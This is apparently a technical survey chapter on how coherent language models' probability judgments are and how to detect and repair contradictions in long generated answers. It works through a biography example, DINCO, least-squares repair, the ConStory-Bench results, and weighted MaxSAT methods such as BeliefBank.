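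The checks that take little compute can miss the fault in the biography. A model would pass the negation check on all three claims if it gave 0.95 to "born in 1920" and 0.05 to its negation, 0.90 and 0.10 for the appointment in 1950, and 0.80 and 0.20 for the age of 35.

Asking the model a conditional question reveals more. If it supposes that she was born in 1920 and appointed in 1950, it should give "aged 35" a probability of zero. Without that supposition, as we have seen, its confidences in those two claims only require the probability to be at most 0.15.

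### How older models did

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. For each pair they asked separately for the probability of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero, for example

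$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

This expression has two positive and two negative terms, and in people such balanced expressions average close to zero. Expressions with one more positive term than negative are too high, and those with two more are too high by about twice as much. The models showed the same pattern. The larger models were closer to zero, but none was coherent.

One explanation is that the model pulls each estimate towards 0.5. Suppose it reports 0.8 times the probability plus 0.1. A claim at 0.95 becomes 0.86 and its negation at 0.05 becomes 0.14, so they still sum to 1. But in the 20-ticket lottery, each ticket's chance of winning rises from 0.05 to 0.14, and the 20 chances sum to 2.8 instead of 1. A model can therefore pass every negation check and still give badly incoherent probabilities for a long list of alternatives.

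Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models that predict news events. They measured incoherence by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. If a model gives 0.8 to both a claim and its negation, the bettor can sell it a bet on each for 80 cents, collect $1.60 and pay out $1 whichever bet wins. Their actual measure uses a market in which prices move as people trade, so it penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. A model failed a check if its answers were about as incoherent as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, or more so.

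By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions taken from prediction markets and 52% on questions written from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often, at 56% and 53%. It failed the conjunction check less often, at 24% and 23%, perhaps because that check allows a range of answers instead of a single value.

They also compared coherence with accuracy across the forecasting systems they tested. The conditional check's correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, so systems that failed it badly also tended to forecast badly. The negation check, which takes the least compute, is a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The comparison covered only a few systems, and better models may simply be better at both coherence and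 accuracy.

### What newer models do

The best models now do better on simple checks. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts on 50 English test items. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%. But all five models put 28–33% of answers in the wrong order on a test where the probability should only rise or only fall as a "dose" increases.

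Results also depend on how the developer reads the confidence. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 negation pairs.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Both above 0.5 | Both below 0.5 |
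|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, probability of the word "yes" | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen would withhold both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs if it used its word probabilities, and would assert both in 47 pairs if it used its stated confidences. The two measures produce opposite errors in the same model, so the incoherence comes partly from how confidence is measured. Qwen ran without step-by-step reasoning here, and Li and colleagues note that another study found GPT-5 almost perfectly coherent on negation.

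Jev did less well on three alternatives than on two. Its confidences in the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its answers to the yes/no questions also differed from its answers to "Which label applies?" by about 0.09. A developer who sets a threshold on one form of question should therefore not apply it to another.

The hardest test is Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which gave seven current models problems with a hidden factor. In one, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's track record whether the paper is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is not, so the overall probability has to be

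$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374\approx0.307.$$

Potash asked for all these probabilities in separate conversations and compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 did significantly worse. On the hardest items, which described the evidence only in words and had several linked claims, Haiku's average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%. Almost all the models' probabilities for the hidden factor summed to 1 or very close to it, so a developer who checked only those sums would have found little wrong.

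Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting incoherence. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around a coherent value, so averaging several of them should help. Gemini's answers stayed incoherent across the wordings. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400–500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400–7,200.

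The gap helps to find unreliable answers, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. In every model, answers with a large gap were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as answers with a small gap. But the size of the gap doesn't show whether to trust the direct answer or the probability implied by the model's other answers. When the gap was large, the implied probability was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

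### Confidences that shift as the model answers

A model's confidences can also be incoherent over time. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B a probability of 0.4. If it answers the question and then reconsiders, its probability for A may change, but the average across its possible answers should still be 0.6. For example, the probability might rise to 0.8 after the model answers A and fall to 0.3 after it answers B, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it fell only to 0.5 after B, the average would be 0.68, and the model would be drifting towards A without having learned anything. Mathematicians call a sequence without such drift a *martingale*.

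In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Sampling five answers in separate conversations beforehand and adding them to the prompt largely prevented the shift. The researchers also trained models to drift less and report that this did not reduce accuracy.

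An average confidence that has stopped drifting is necessary for coherence over time but not sufficient. It also concerns only one question at a time, so a model could settle on 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 for the biography's three claims whether or not those confidences agree with one another.

New information should change confidence only if it is relevant. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) added evidence from unrelated questions to science questions, and GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861. This suggests that a developer who asks a model to suppose earlier claims, as a sequential threshold requires, may get a different confidence just because the prompt is longer. The experiment isn't a pure test of coherence, though, because the model could also change its answer.

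### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

The check on mutually exclusive alternatives can also be used to correct a model's confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model with no knowledge of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked about each year separately, it might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and 60% that he was born in 1990. They suspect that mentioning a claim is enough to make the model more likely to accept it, especially on subjects where it has little knowledge.

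Their method, DINCO, has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate conversation. It then divides the original confidence by the total:

$$\text{corrected confidence}=\frac{p}{\max(1,\;p+r_1+\dots+r_m)},$$

where p is the confidence in the original claim and r₁ to rₘ are those in its rivals. In the example the total is 1.2, so each birth year drops to 0.5. If the total is below 1, the confidence stays as it was, because the list may have left out the right answer.

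The model must rate each candidate in a separate conversation, because if it saw them all together, it could make its numbers sum to 1 by arithmetic and hide the problem. The rivals must also contradict the original claim. "Born in the spring of 1980" doesn't contradict "born in 1980", for example. Two wordings of the same rival should count once. DINCO uses a second, smaller model to judge whether claims contradict or repeat one another, and gives less weight to rivals that don't contradict the original or that repeat another rival. It then averages the result with the share of fresh answers that agree with the claim.

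On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.240 for its unadjusted P(True) to 0.097, and raised its AUC from 0.817 to 0.879. DINCO used ten calls to the model and still did better than comparing 100 fresh answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested it on the claims in generated biographies:

| Model and method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: P(True) | 0.433 | 0.625 |
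| Qwen3-8B: agreement with fresh drafts | 0.162 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B: DINCO | 0.076 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 3 4B: P(True) | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 4B: agreement with fresh drafts | 0.197 | 0.787 |
| Gemma 3 4B: DINCO | 0.172 | 0.793 |

In biographies, DINCO gives better-calibrated confidences than agreement with fresh drafts, but the two methods separate true claims from false ones about equally well.

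DINCO may not fix the director's biography, because it compares each claim only with that claim's rivals. If the model gives 0.95 to 1920 and almost nothing to any other birth year, DINCO leaves the 0.95 in place. The same can happen with the appointment and the age. The method would catch the contradiction only if the model, when asked, also gave high confidence to her being 29 or 30 at her appointment.

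### Repairing the biography

Since at least one of the three claims is false, their confidences must sum to at most 2 to be consistent. They currently sum to 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.65.

A *least-squares repair* replaces them with the nearest coherent values. It chooses q₁, q₂ and q₃, each between 0 and 1, to minimize

$$(q_1-0.95)^2+(q_2-0.90)^2+(q_3-0.80)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_1+q_2+q_3\le 2.$$

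Spreading the excess of 0.65 evenly removes it with the smallest total squared change, because squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Each confidence falls by 0.65/3 ≈ 0.217, to 0.733 for the birth year, 0.683 for the appointment and 0.583 for the age. These confidences are coherent, and they imply that exactly one claim is false, with probability 0.267 that it is the birth year, 0.317 that it is the appointment and 0.417 that it is the age.

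The repaired confidences are closer to the truth whichever claim is false. To measure this, we can score a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and add up the squared differences from the three confidences:

| False claim | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Appointment | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Age | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If more than one claim is false, the improvement is larger. This follows from a general result that Zhu and Griffiths credit to Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew: for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set closer to the truth. The result concerns total error, so the repair can still make an individual confidence worse. If only the age is false, the repair lowers the confidence in the true birth year from 0.95 to 0.733.

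What the model then asserts depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Claims asserted before repair | Claims asserted after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | All three | All three |
| 0.6 | All three | Birth year and appointment |
| 0.7 | All three | Birth year |
| 0.75 | All three | None |

At a threshold of 0.55, the model still contradicts itself even though its confidences are now coherent. Coherent confidences rule out contradictions only among fewer than 1/(1 − t) claims, which is 2.2 at t = 0.55 and 3.3 at t = 0.7. The original confidences broke this bound, and the repair restores it, but larger sets of claims can still be contradictory. The repair changes nothing in the lottery, because the 20 confidences there are already coherent.

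At the original threshold of 0.75, the repair removes all three claims, although two of them may well be true. Spreading the reduction evenly treats the three estimates as equally reliable, which they may not be. Suppose labelled examples show that the model's claims about ages are much less reliable than its dates, so the developer gives changes to the age a quarter of the weight given to changes in the other two. The confidence in the age then falls by 0.433 to 0.367, and the other two fall by 0.108 each, to 0.842 and 0.792. The model can assert the birth year and the appointment, but only because the developer had evidence from outside the answer.

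Paleka and colleagues tried a similar repair on GPT-4o mini's forecasts. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its negation, and replaced the forecasts with coherent ones. This improved coherence on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve coherence on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. That is compatible with the general result, which guarantees a smaller total error over the related questions but not a smaller error on the one the user asked.

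### Where the repair fails

The repair requires knowing how the claims are related. If the director took charge temporarily in 1950 and permanently in 1955, "appointed in 1950" and "aged 35 when appointed" could both be true of a woman born in 1920, because they would refer to different appointments. A developer who assumed a contradiction would lower three correct confidences. Such mistakes can make calibration much worse. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin left out the model that judges how claims are related, the calibration error of confidences normalized against those of rival claims rose from 0.171 to 0.358 on TriviaQA.

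The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of claims. Each claim can be true or false, so ten claims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and 50 have about 10¹⁵. A general repair would have to determine which combinations are possible and then find the nearest coherent confidences, which is impractical for a long biography without a shortcut.

One shortcut is to repair small groups of claims, but this can miss an inconsistency across the full set. Suppose a model gives each of the 20 lottery claims a confidence of 0.96. Any 19 of these confidences are coherent together, because the remaining ticket could have a 24% chance of winning. All 20 are incoherent, because they imply that the tickets' chances of winning sum to 0.8 instead of 1. A developer who knows the lottery's rules can find this error with one equation, but the claims in a biography rarely have such a simple structure.

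Coherent confidences can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass all their checks by giving 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each negation, whatever the question. Coherent confidences can even be high for false claims. Suppose a model gave 0.05 to the director's birth in 1920, and 0.95 each to her appointment in 1950 and her age of 35 at the time. The three would sum to 1.95 and need no repair, because the limit for three claims that can't all be true is 2. At a threshold of 0.75, the model would assert that she was appointed in 1950 at the age of 35, even if she was born in 1920.

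## Finding contradictions in a long answer

Checking the confidences behind a long answer takes too many questions, so a developer can instead search the finished text for claims that cannot all be true. The search doesn't use confidences, so it works on text from any model or person. The main difficulty is the number of combinations of claims to check.

### Choosing which claims to compare

After dividing the answer into claims, a program has to make each claim understandable on its own. It replaces "she", "Dr Hale" and "the new director" with one name if they all refer to the same person, and turns "three years later" into a year. If the program treats a mother and daughter who share a surname as one person, it will report a contradiction between two correct birth years. If it treats "Dr Hale" and "the new director" as different people when they are the same person, it will miss real contradictions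 between claims about her.

An answer with 60 claims has 60 × 59/2 = 1,770 pairs of claims. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs will raise about 18 false alarms, so if the answer contains one real contradiction, at least 18 of 19 alarms will be wrong. Testing all 34,220 groups of three at the same error rate would add about 342 false alarms. The error rate would have to be below 0.06% to average one false alarm per answer on pairs alone.

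Most pairs of claims are unrelated, so a program can skip them. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia et al., 2025) describes a procedure for legal documents that compares each sentence with no more than its five closest matches. For 60 claims, that leaves at most 300 pairs, and a 1% error rate would produce at most three false alarms. The real number is probably higher, because similar sentences are harder to judge than unrelated ones.

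A small model called an entailment classifier then labels each remaining pair by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. If it finds a contradiction, or its confidence is 0.7 or lower, the program passes the pair to a language model (GPT-4o), which checks whether both statements can be true at once. The program combines the two yes-or-no verdicts, weighting each by its confidence, so when they disagree the program uses the more confident one. This is risky if the language model's stated confidence is unreliable. People then review the pairs that are still judged contradictory.

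These settings don't suit every text. Mantravadi and colleagues drop sentences of fewer than ten words, which is reasonable for contracts, but all three contradictory claims in the director's biography are shorter than that.

### Contradictions that no pair contains

Even a perfect pairwise detector would miss the contradiction in the director's biography, because any two of the three claims can be true together.

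*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a story by a language model. A label dates a box of donated books to 1983, and a character remembers being in middle school when her grandmother donated them. The two statements conflict only because the character was in middle school in the late 1970s.

To catch errors like these, a program builds a timeline of each person's dated events and calculates the intervals between them. For the biography, it subtracts 1920 from 1950, finds that the director was 29 or 30, and compares this with the stated age of 35. Adding the calculated age to the list of claims also lets a pairwise detector find the contradiction, since "aged 29 or 30 when appointed" contradicts "aged 35 when appointed".

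Arithmetic checks do the same for totals and percentages. In the earlier example of twelve monthly sales figures that don't add up to the annual total, the contradiction involves 13 claims. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose 13 claims out of 60, but a program given the figures that make up the total has to compute only one sum.

A logic solver handles more general cases. This is a program that takes a list of conditions and determines whether any set of values meets all of them. For the biography, the conditions would be

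$$b=1920,\qquad a=1950,\qquad g=35,\qquad a-b-1\le g\le a-b,$$

where b is the year of birth, a the year of appointment and g her age at the time. No values meet all four conditions. Many solvers can also return a smaller set of conditions that already conflict, which tells the developer which claims to examine. The solver's answer is only as good as the translation from text into conditions, though, and a language model usually has to do the translating.

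A developer can also give the whole answer to a language model and ask it to find any contradictions. This could catch conflicts among three or more claims without anyone having to translate the claims into formulas, but the model may overlook such conflicts.

The number of claims in a contradiction can also help identify its cause. As shown earlier, if the confidences are coherent and the threshold is 0.5 or more, no two claims that pass can contradict each other. So if a pairwise detector correctly finds a contradiction in an answer that passed such a threshold, the confidences were incoherent. Coherent confidences still allow contradictions that involve three or more claims, but a pairwise detector cannot find them.

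### How often long texts contradict themselves

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2023) reports an early measurement. Models wrote a sentence twice at the same point in a text, and the two versions contradicted each other for 15.7% to 22.9% of sentences, depending on the model. A finished text would contain only one of the versions, so these figures don't measure how often a model's answers contradict themselves.

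Later work looks for contradictions between different places in one text. The most detailed results come from ConStory-Bench, the test that Li, Guo and colleagues introduced in March 2026. It has 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, divided into four tasks:

- **Generation** (751 requests): write a story from a minimal plot.
- **Continuation** (432): continue a given opening.
- **Expansion** (422): develop a fairly complete outline.
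- **Completion** (395): connect a given beginning and ending.

A program called ConStory-Checker uses the language model o4-mini to extract suspicious passages, compare them in pairs and record the quotations that support each verdict. It looks for 19 types of error in five categories:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
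| Characterization | Conflicting memories; implausible knowledge; changing skills; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Broken rules of the story's world; broken social norms; changing geography |
| Facts and details | Changing appearance; confused names; conflicting quantities |
| Narrative and style | Changes of perspective, tone or style |

Some of these errors, such as an abandoned plot line or a sudden change of tone, aren't contradictions in the sense used here because they don't make two claims incompatible. For most of the models, facts and timelines accounted for more errors than the other categories.

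The table gives results for a selection of the models. LongWriter-Zero and LongAlign-13B are models that researchers adapted for long texts.

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,091 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
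| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.66 |

The paper's tables give slightly different figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The rates are low. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 errors per story, so the checker found errors in at most 9% of its stories. SuperWriter and DOME, two systems that plan and write a story in several steps, had 0.67 and 1.03 errors per 10,000 words, so planning alone did not give them lower error rates than the best single models.

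Error rates also varied by task, and most models did worst when they had to invent a story from a minimal plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words on this generation task and 0.39 on continuation. GPT-5 was an exception. Its error rate was highest, at 0.19, on stories that had to reach a given ending.

Errors increased roughly in proportion to length, although the correlation varied from 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs of claims, so if every pair were equally likely to conflict, errors would have risen much faster than they did. But a checker's false alarms can grow with the number of pairs it tests.

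### Where the errors fall and what predicts them

Li, Guo and colleagues recorded where each fact first appeared and where the story later contradicted it. Facts typically appeared 15–30% of the way through. The paper places most contradictions at 40–60%, but its averages for individual types are mostly somewhat earlier, between 34% and 49%. The average distance between fact and contradiction was 31% of the story for geography and 30% for dates, but only 5% for changes of perspective. In a 9,000-word story, 30% is 2,700 words, so a program that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would miss many conflicting dates.

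Contradictions over places and dates are only slightly closer together than they would be by chance, since two points picked at random in a text are on average a third of its length apart. The positions of the contradictions may partly reflect where in a text o4-mini is good at noticing errors.

Some types of error tend to occur together. Stories with errors of fact and detail were somewhat more likely to contain errors of characterization (a correlation of 0.30) and of setting (0.26). Errors of style were almost uncorrelated with the other categories. Finding one factual error is therefore a modest reason to check the rest of a story more closely.

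The researchers also tested whether models are less certain when they make these errors. They measured *entropy*, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and rises as it spreads the probability over more alternatives. Average entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 19% for a smaller Qwen3 model and 12% for a larger one. The larger model gave the tokens it chose an average probability of 0.65 in those passages, compared with 0.69 overall.

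This is weak evidence for a warning signal. Contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are harder to predict than ordinary words even when they are right. A fairer test would have compared wrong dates with correct ones. The difference in averages also doesn't show how many errors the signal would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### How far to trust the detector

To test ConStory-Checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had another Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 errors planted in them. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that were right, was 0.884, and its *recall*, the share of planted errors it found, was 0.55. Two professional writers of web novels found only 14% or 17% of the errors on average, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

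If the checker had the same precision and recall on spontaneous errors as on planted ones, the true number of errors would be about 1.6 times the reported number (0.884/0.55). But its precision can't be the same, because the 72 reports that matched no planted error amount to 0.36 per story, four times the rate at which the checker reported errors of any kind in GPT-5's stories. Either the checker raises fewer false alarms on ordinary stories, or some of the 72 were real errors that nobody had planted. The second explanation is plausible, because the model that wrote these stories averaged 0.27 reported errors per story in the main test, which would come to 54 in 200 stories.

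Some published examples of contradictions are doubtful too. In one story, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house, and a later sentence describes a night when the opera house was full of anticipation. The checker reported a contradiction, but the later sentence could describe a time before the building was ruined. Neither a program nor a person can be sure without knowing when each event happened.

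A detector should also show where the contradiction is. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* that earlier work counted a success whenever the inconsistent sentence was among those the detector flagged. A detector that flags every sentence would then score perfectly. They use ContraDoc, a collection of 449 inconsistent and 442 consistent documents. The inconsistent documents average 38 sentences, with one labelled as inconsistent, so flagging every sentence would give a precision of only about 3%.

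Their own method prompts a model to list inconsistent sentences, deletes those sentences and repeats the prompt until the model lists no more. The model then reviews the full list and keeps only the sentences it still labels inconsistent. With GPT-4o and a Llama 3.2 model, this method located inconsistent sentences better than a single prompt. It had no clear advantage at detecting whether a document contained any inconsistency.

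### Reports and legal documents

Stories are an imperfect guide to factual writing, because an author can contradict an earlier statement on purpose. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for spontaneous contradictions in research reports. The researchers gave 100 tasks to nine systems that search the web and write long reports, then used GPT-5.2 to count the factual and logical contradictions in each report. They converted the counts into scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores for fewer contradictions. The systems' average scores ranged from 76.2 to 92.4, so GPT-5.2 found contradictions in reports from every system. These scores are not the percentage of reports that were consistent.

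The agent that Ma and colleagues built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the lowest score, despite having the best overall result. The same model scored 84.0 with its own search tools. The agent may have scored lower because it writes each section with access to only the titles, summaries and outlines of the earlier ones. A figure in the second section could then conflict with one in the fifth without both ever being in the model's context together.

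Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy in these results. Grok's reports had the second-highest consistency score, 89.2, but scored only 17.7 out of 100 for whether the cited sources supported the reports' claims. The agent with the highest citation score, 68.6, had the second-lowest consistency score.

*ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logical quality of research reports, describes numbers that are individually reasonable but that the system never reconciled. Pairwise tests can miss this kind of contradiction. The evidence is qualitative and comes from reports that often lost in comparisons with others, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

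The evidence for legal text comes from 50 synthetic documents for a fictional aerospace company, to which Mantravadi and colleagues deliberately added contradictions over dates, amounts, procedures and the scope of rules. For instance, one statement requires remote work and another forbids it. Human reviewers noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases. The result shows how easily readers overlook contradictions in formal documents, but not how often language models produce them.

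Inserted contradictions are useful for measuring recall because the researchers know the right answer, but they may be easier or harder to find than spontaneous ones. Mantravadi and colleagues told their model to avoid hedging words such as "however" and to blend each contradiction into the text. This could hide the contradictions from readers but also make them unusually clear conflicts for a classifier to detect.

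### Surprising words as a cheap signal

A language model already calculates a probability for each token it writes, so if contradictions make certain words improbable, they might be detectable with almost no extra computation. Shi, Hauer and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (2026). A word's *surprisal* is −log P(word | context), so it is high when the model gives the word a low probability. They put each pair into the frame "Since …, therefore …" and averaged the surprisal of the main words in the second sentence.

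They ran the test on four small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

| Sentence pairs | AUC across the four models |
|---|---|
| SNLI, a general collection labelled by people | 0.67–0.70 |
| Simple facts from Wikidata | 0.98–1.00 |
| Statements about where people are, some with negation | 0.56–0.87 |

The near-perfect results on Wikidata are misleading. A typical contradiction there pairs the fact that Valletta is the capital of Malta with the claim that Brasília is. The model would assign the second sentence a low probability even without the first, because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Accuracy fell when Shi and colleagues put the false sentence first. A biography that begins with a false date and later gives the correct one would pose the same problem.

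Negation also caused problems. After "John is not in the kitchen", one model still assigned "kitchen" low surprisal in "John is in the kitchen", probably because a word that has just appeared is more predictable, even when repeating it creates a contradiction.

In a sample of SNLI where 31% of pairs were contradictory, the best threshold on surprisal gave about 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for always answering "no contradiction". Contradictory pairs are much rarer in a long answer, so surprisal alone would raise too many false alarms. It might still help choose which claims a better detector examines first. However, it saves less compute than it seems to if a developer uses the "Since …, therefore …" frame, because the model must then run on each pair.

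### What to report

A count of contradictions is hard to interpret without the length of the text. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story in ConStory-Bench, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. Readers can use contradictions per answer to judge how likely a given answer is to cause trouble, and contradictions per thousand words to compare answers of different lengths.

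Even the rate per word depends on how it is averaged. LongAlign-13B made 0.20 errors per story in stories averaging 1,624 words, or about 1.2 per 10,000 words. Its published rate is 3.66, three times as high, because Li, Guo and colleagues averaged the rates of individual stories. One error in a 500-word story counts as 20 per 10,000 words, so a few short stories with errors can greatly raise the average.

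A report of these figures should include the detector's precision and recall. Suppose a detector with ConStory-Checker's measured precision (0.884) and recall (0.55) finds two contradictions in a 1,200-word answer, or 1.7 per thousand words. The best estimate of the true number is 2 × 0.884/0.55, or about 3.2 contradictions, which is 2.7 per thousand words. A developer who switches to a detector with higher recall may see the count rise even though the answers haven't changed.

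The amount of content matters just as much, because an empty answer contains no contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each story by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. An 8,000-word story with one error then scores the same as a 4,000-word story with none. This stops very short stories from winning but rewards padding. For factual answers, it would be better to report how many distinct, relevant claims each answer contains and how many are true.

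None of these studies measured how contradictions change with a confidence threshold. Li, Guo and colleagues came closest by proposing to check a story whenever entropy rises above some level, but they did not test this. An experiment on thresholds would need to compare them with random deletion, because removing claims at random also reduces contradictions. If a program deletes 30 of 60 claims at random, both claims in a contradictory pair remain with probability (30/60) × (29/59), or about 0.25. All three claims in a contradiction like the one in the biography remain with probability 0.12. A threshold that halves the number of claims would therefore have to remove more than three quarters of the contradictory pairs to do better than random deletion.

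## Removing contradictions while writing and afterwards

A detector can show that the director cannot have been born in 1920 and appointed in 1950 at the age of 35, but a developer still has to decide which of the three claims to change. Some methods choose which claims to keep from the finished list. Others intervene while the model is writing, or train it to contradict itself less often.

### Weighing claims against one another

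The usual way to choose which claims to keep is *weighted satisfiability*, or weighted MaxSAT. Each claim and each logical constraint between claims gets a weight. A solver then labels every claim true or false to minimize the total weight of the beliefs and constraints it violates. Constraints that must hold, such as arithmetic, get an infinite weight.

A natural weight for a claim with confidence p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) score a set of labels by multiplying the odds of the claims labelled true. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best set is the one whose claims labelled false have the lowest total log-odds.

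In the biography, the solver has to reject at least one of the three claims:

| Claim rejected | Confidence | Weight broken | Probability that it alone is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1920 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.11 |
| Appointed in 1950 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| Aged 35 when appointed | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.54 |

Rejecting the age violates the least weight, so the age is the claim to remove. The last column is calculated as if the claims would be independent if they didn't contradict one another. The probability that only the age is false would then be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.171. But the case in which all three are true, with a probability of 0.684, is impossible. Dividing 0.171 by the remaining 0.316 gives 0.54.

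The solver therefore finds the most probable combination, which may not be very probable. "Born in 1920 and appointed in 1950" has a probability of only 0.54, too low for a whole-answer threshold of 0.75. The problem is worse in the lottery, where all 20 claims have equal weight. The solver rejects an arbitrary one and keeps the other 19, which have a 0.05 probability of all being true.

### From BeliefBank to REFLEX

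Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied this method in *BeliefBank* to answers from Macaw, a question-answering language model. They asked it yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants and stored each answer with its confidence. A solver then compared the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". The answers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

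Macaw's errors were mostly false statements it had affirmed. For example, it answered that a pine is a plant and also that a pine is a vertebrate. The solver marked the second answer false because rejecting the first would have contradicted other answers, such as "a pine is a tree".

The same arithmetic can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked these traits to being a cat. Together, the rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to "a rat is a cat".

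The choice of weights affects which claims the solver rejects. BeliefBank uses scaled confidences, not log-odds. Suppose a claim with confidence 0.99 contradicts each of two claims with confidence 0.6. If the weights are the confidences themselves, rejecting the first claim gives up a weight of 0.99 and rejecting the other two gives up 1.2, so the solver rejects the claim that was almost certain. With log-odds, the first claim has a weight of 4.60 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so the solver keeps the first claim.

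BeliefBank needed people to select its rules. Three later systems obtained the constraints automatically:

| System | Source of the constraints | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank (2021) | Rules selected by people | F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 |
| Maieutic prompting (2022) | The model's explanations | 72.5% accuracy on Com2Sense, against 61.4% for voting |
| ConCoRD (2022) | An entailment classifier | F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 |
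| REFLEX (2023) | Rules the model generates and checks | Consistency from 87.0% to 96.1%; accuracy from 79.4% to 79.9% |

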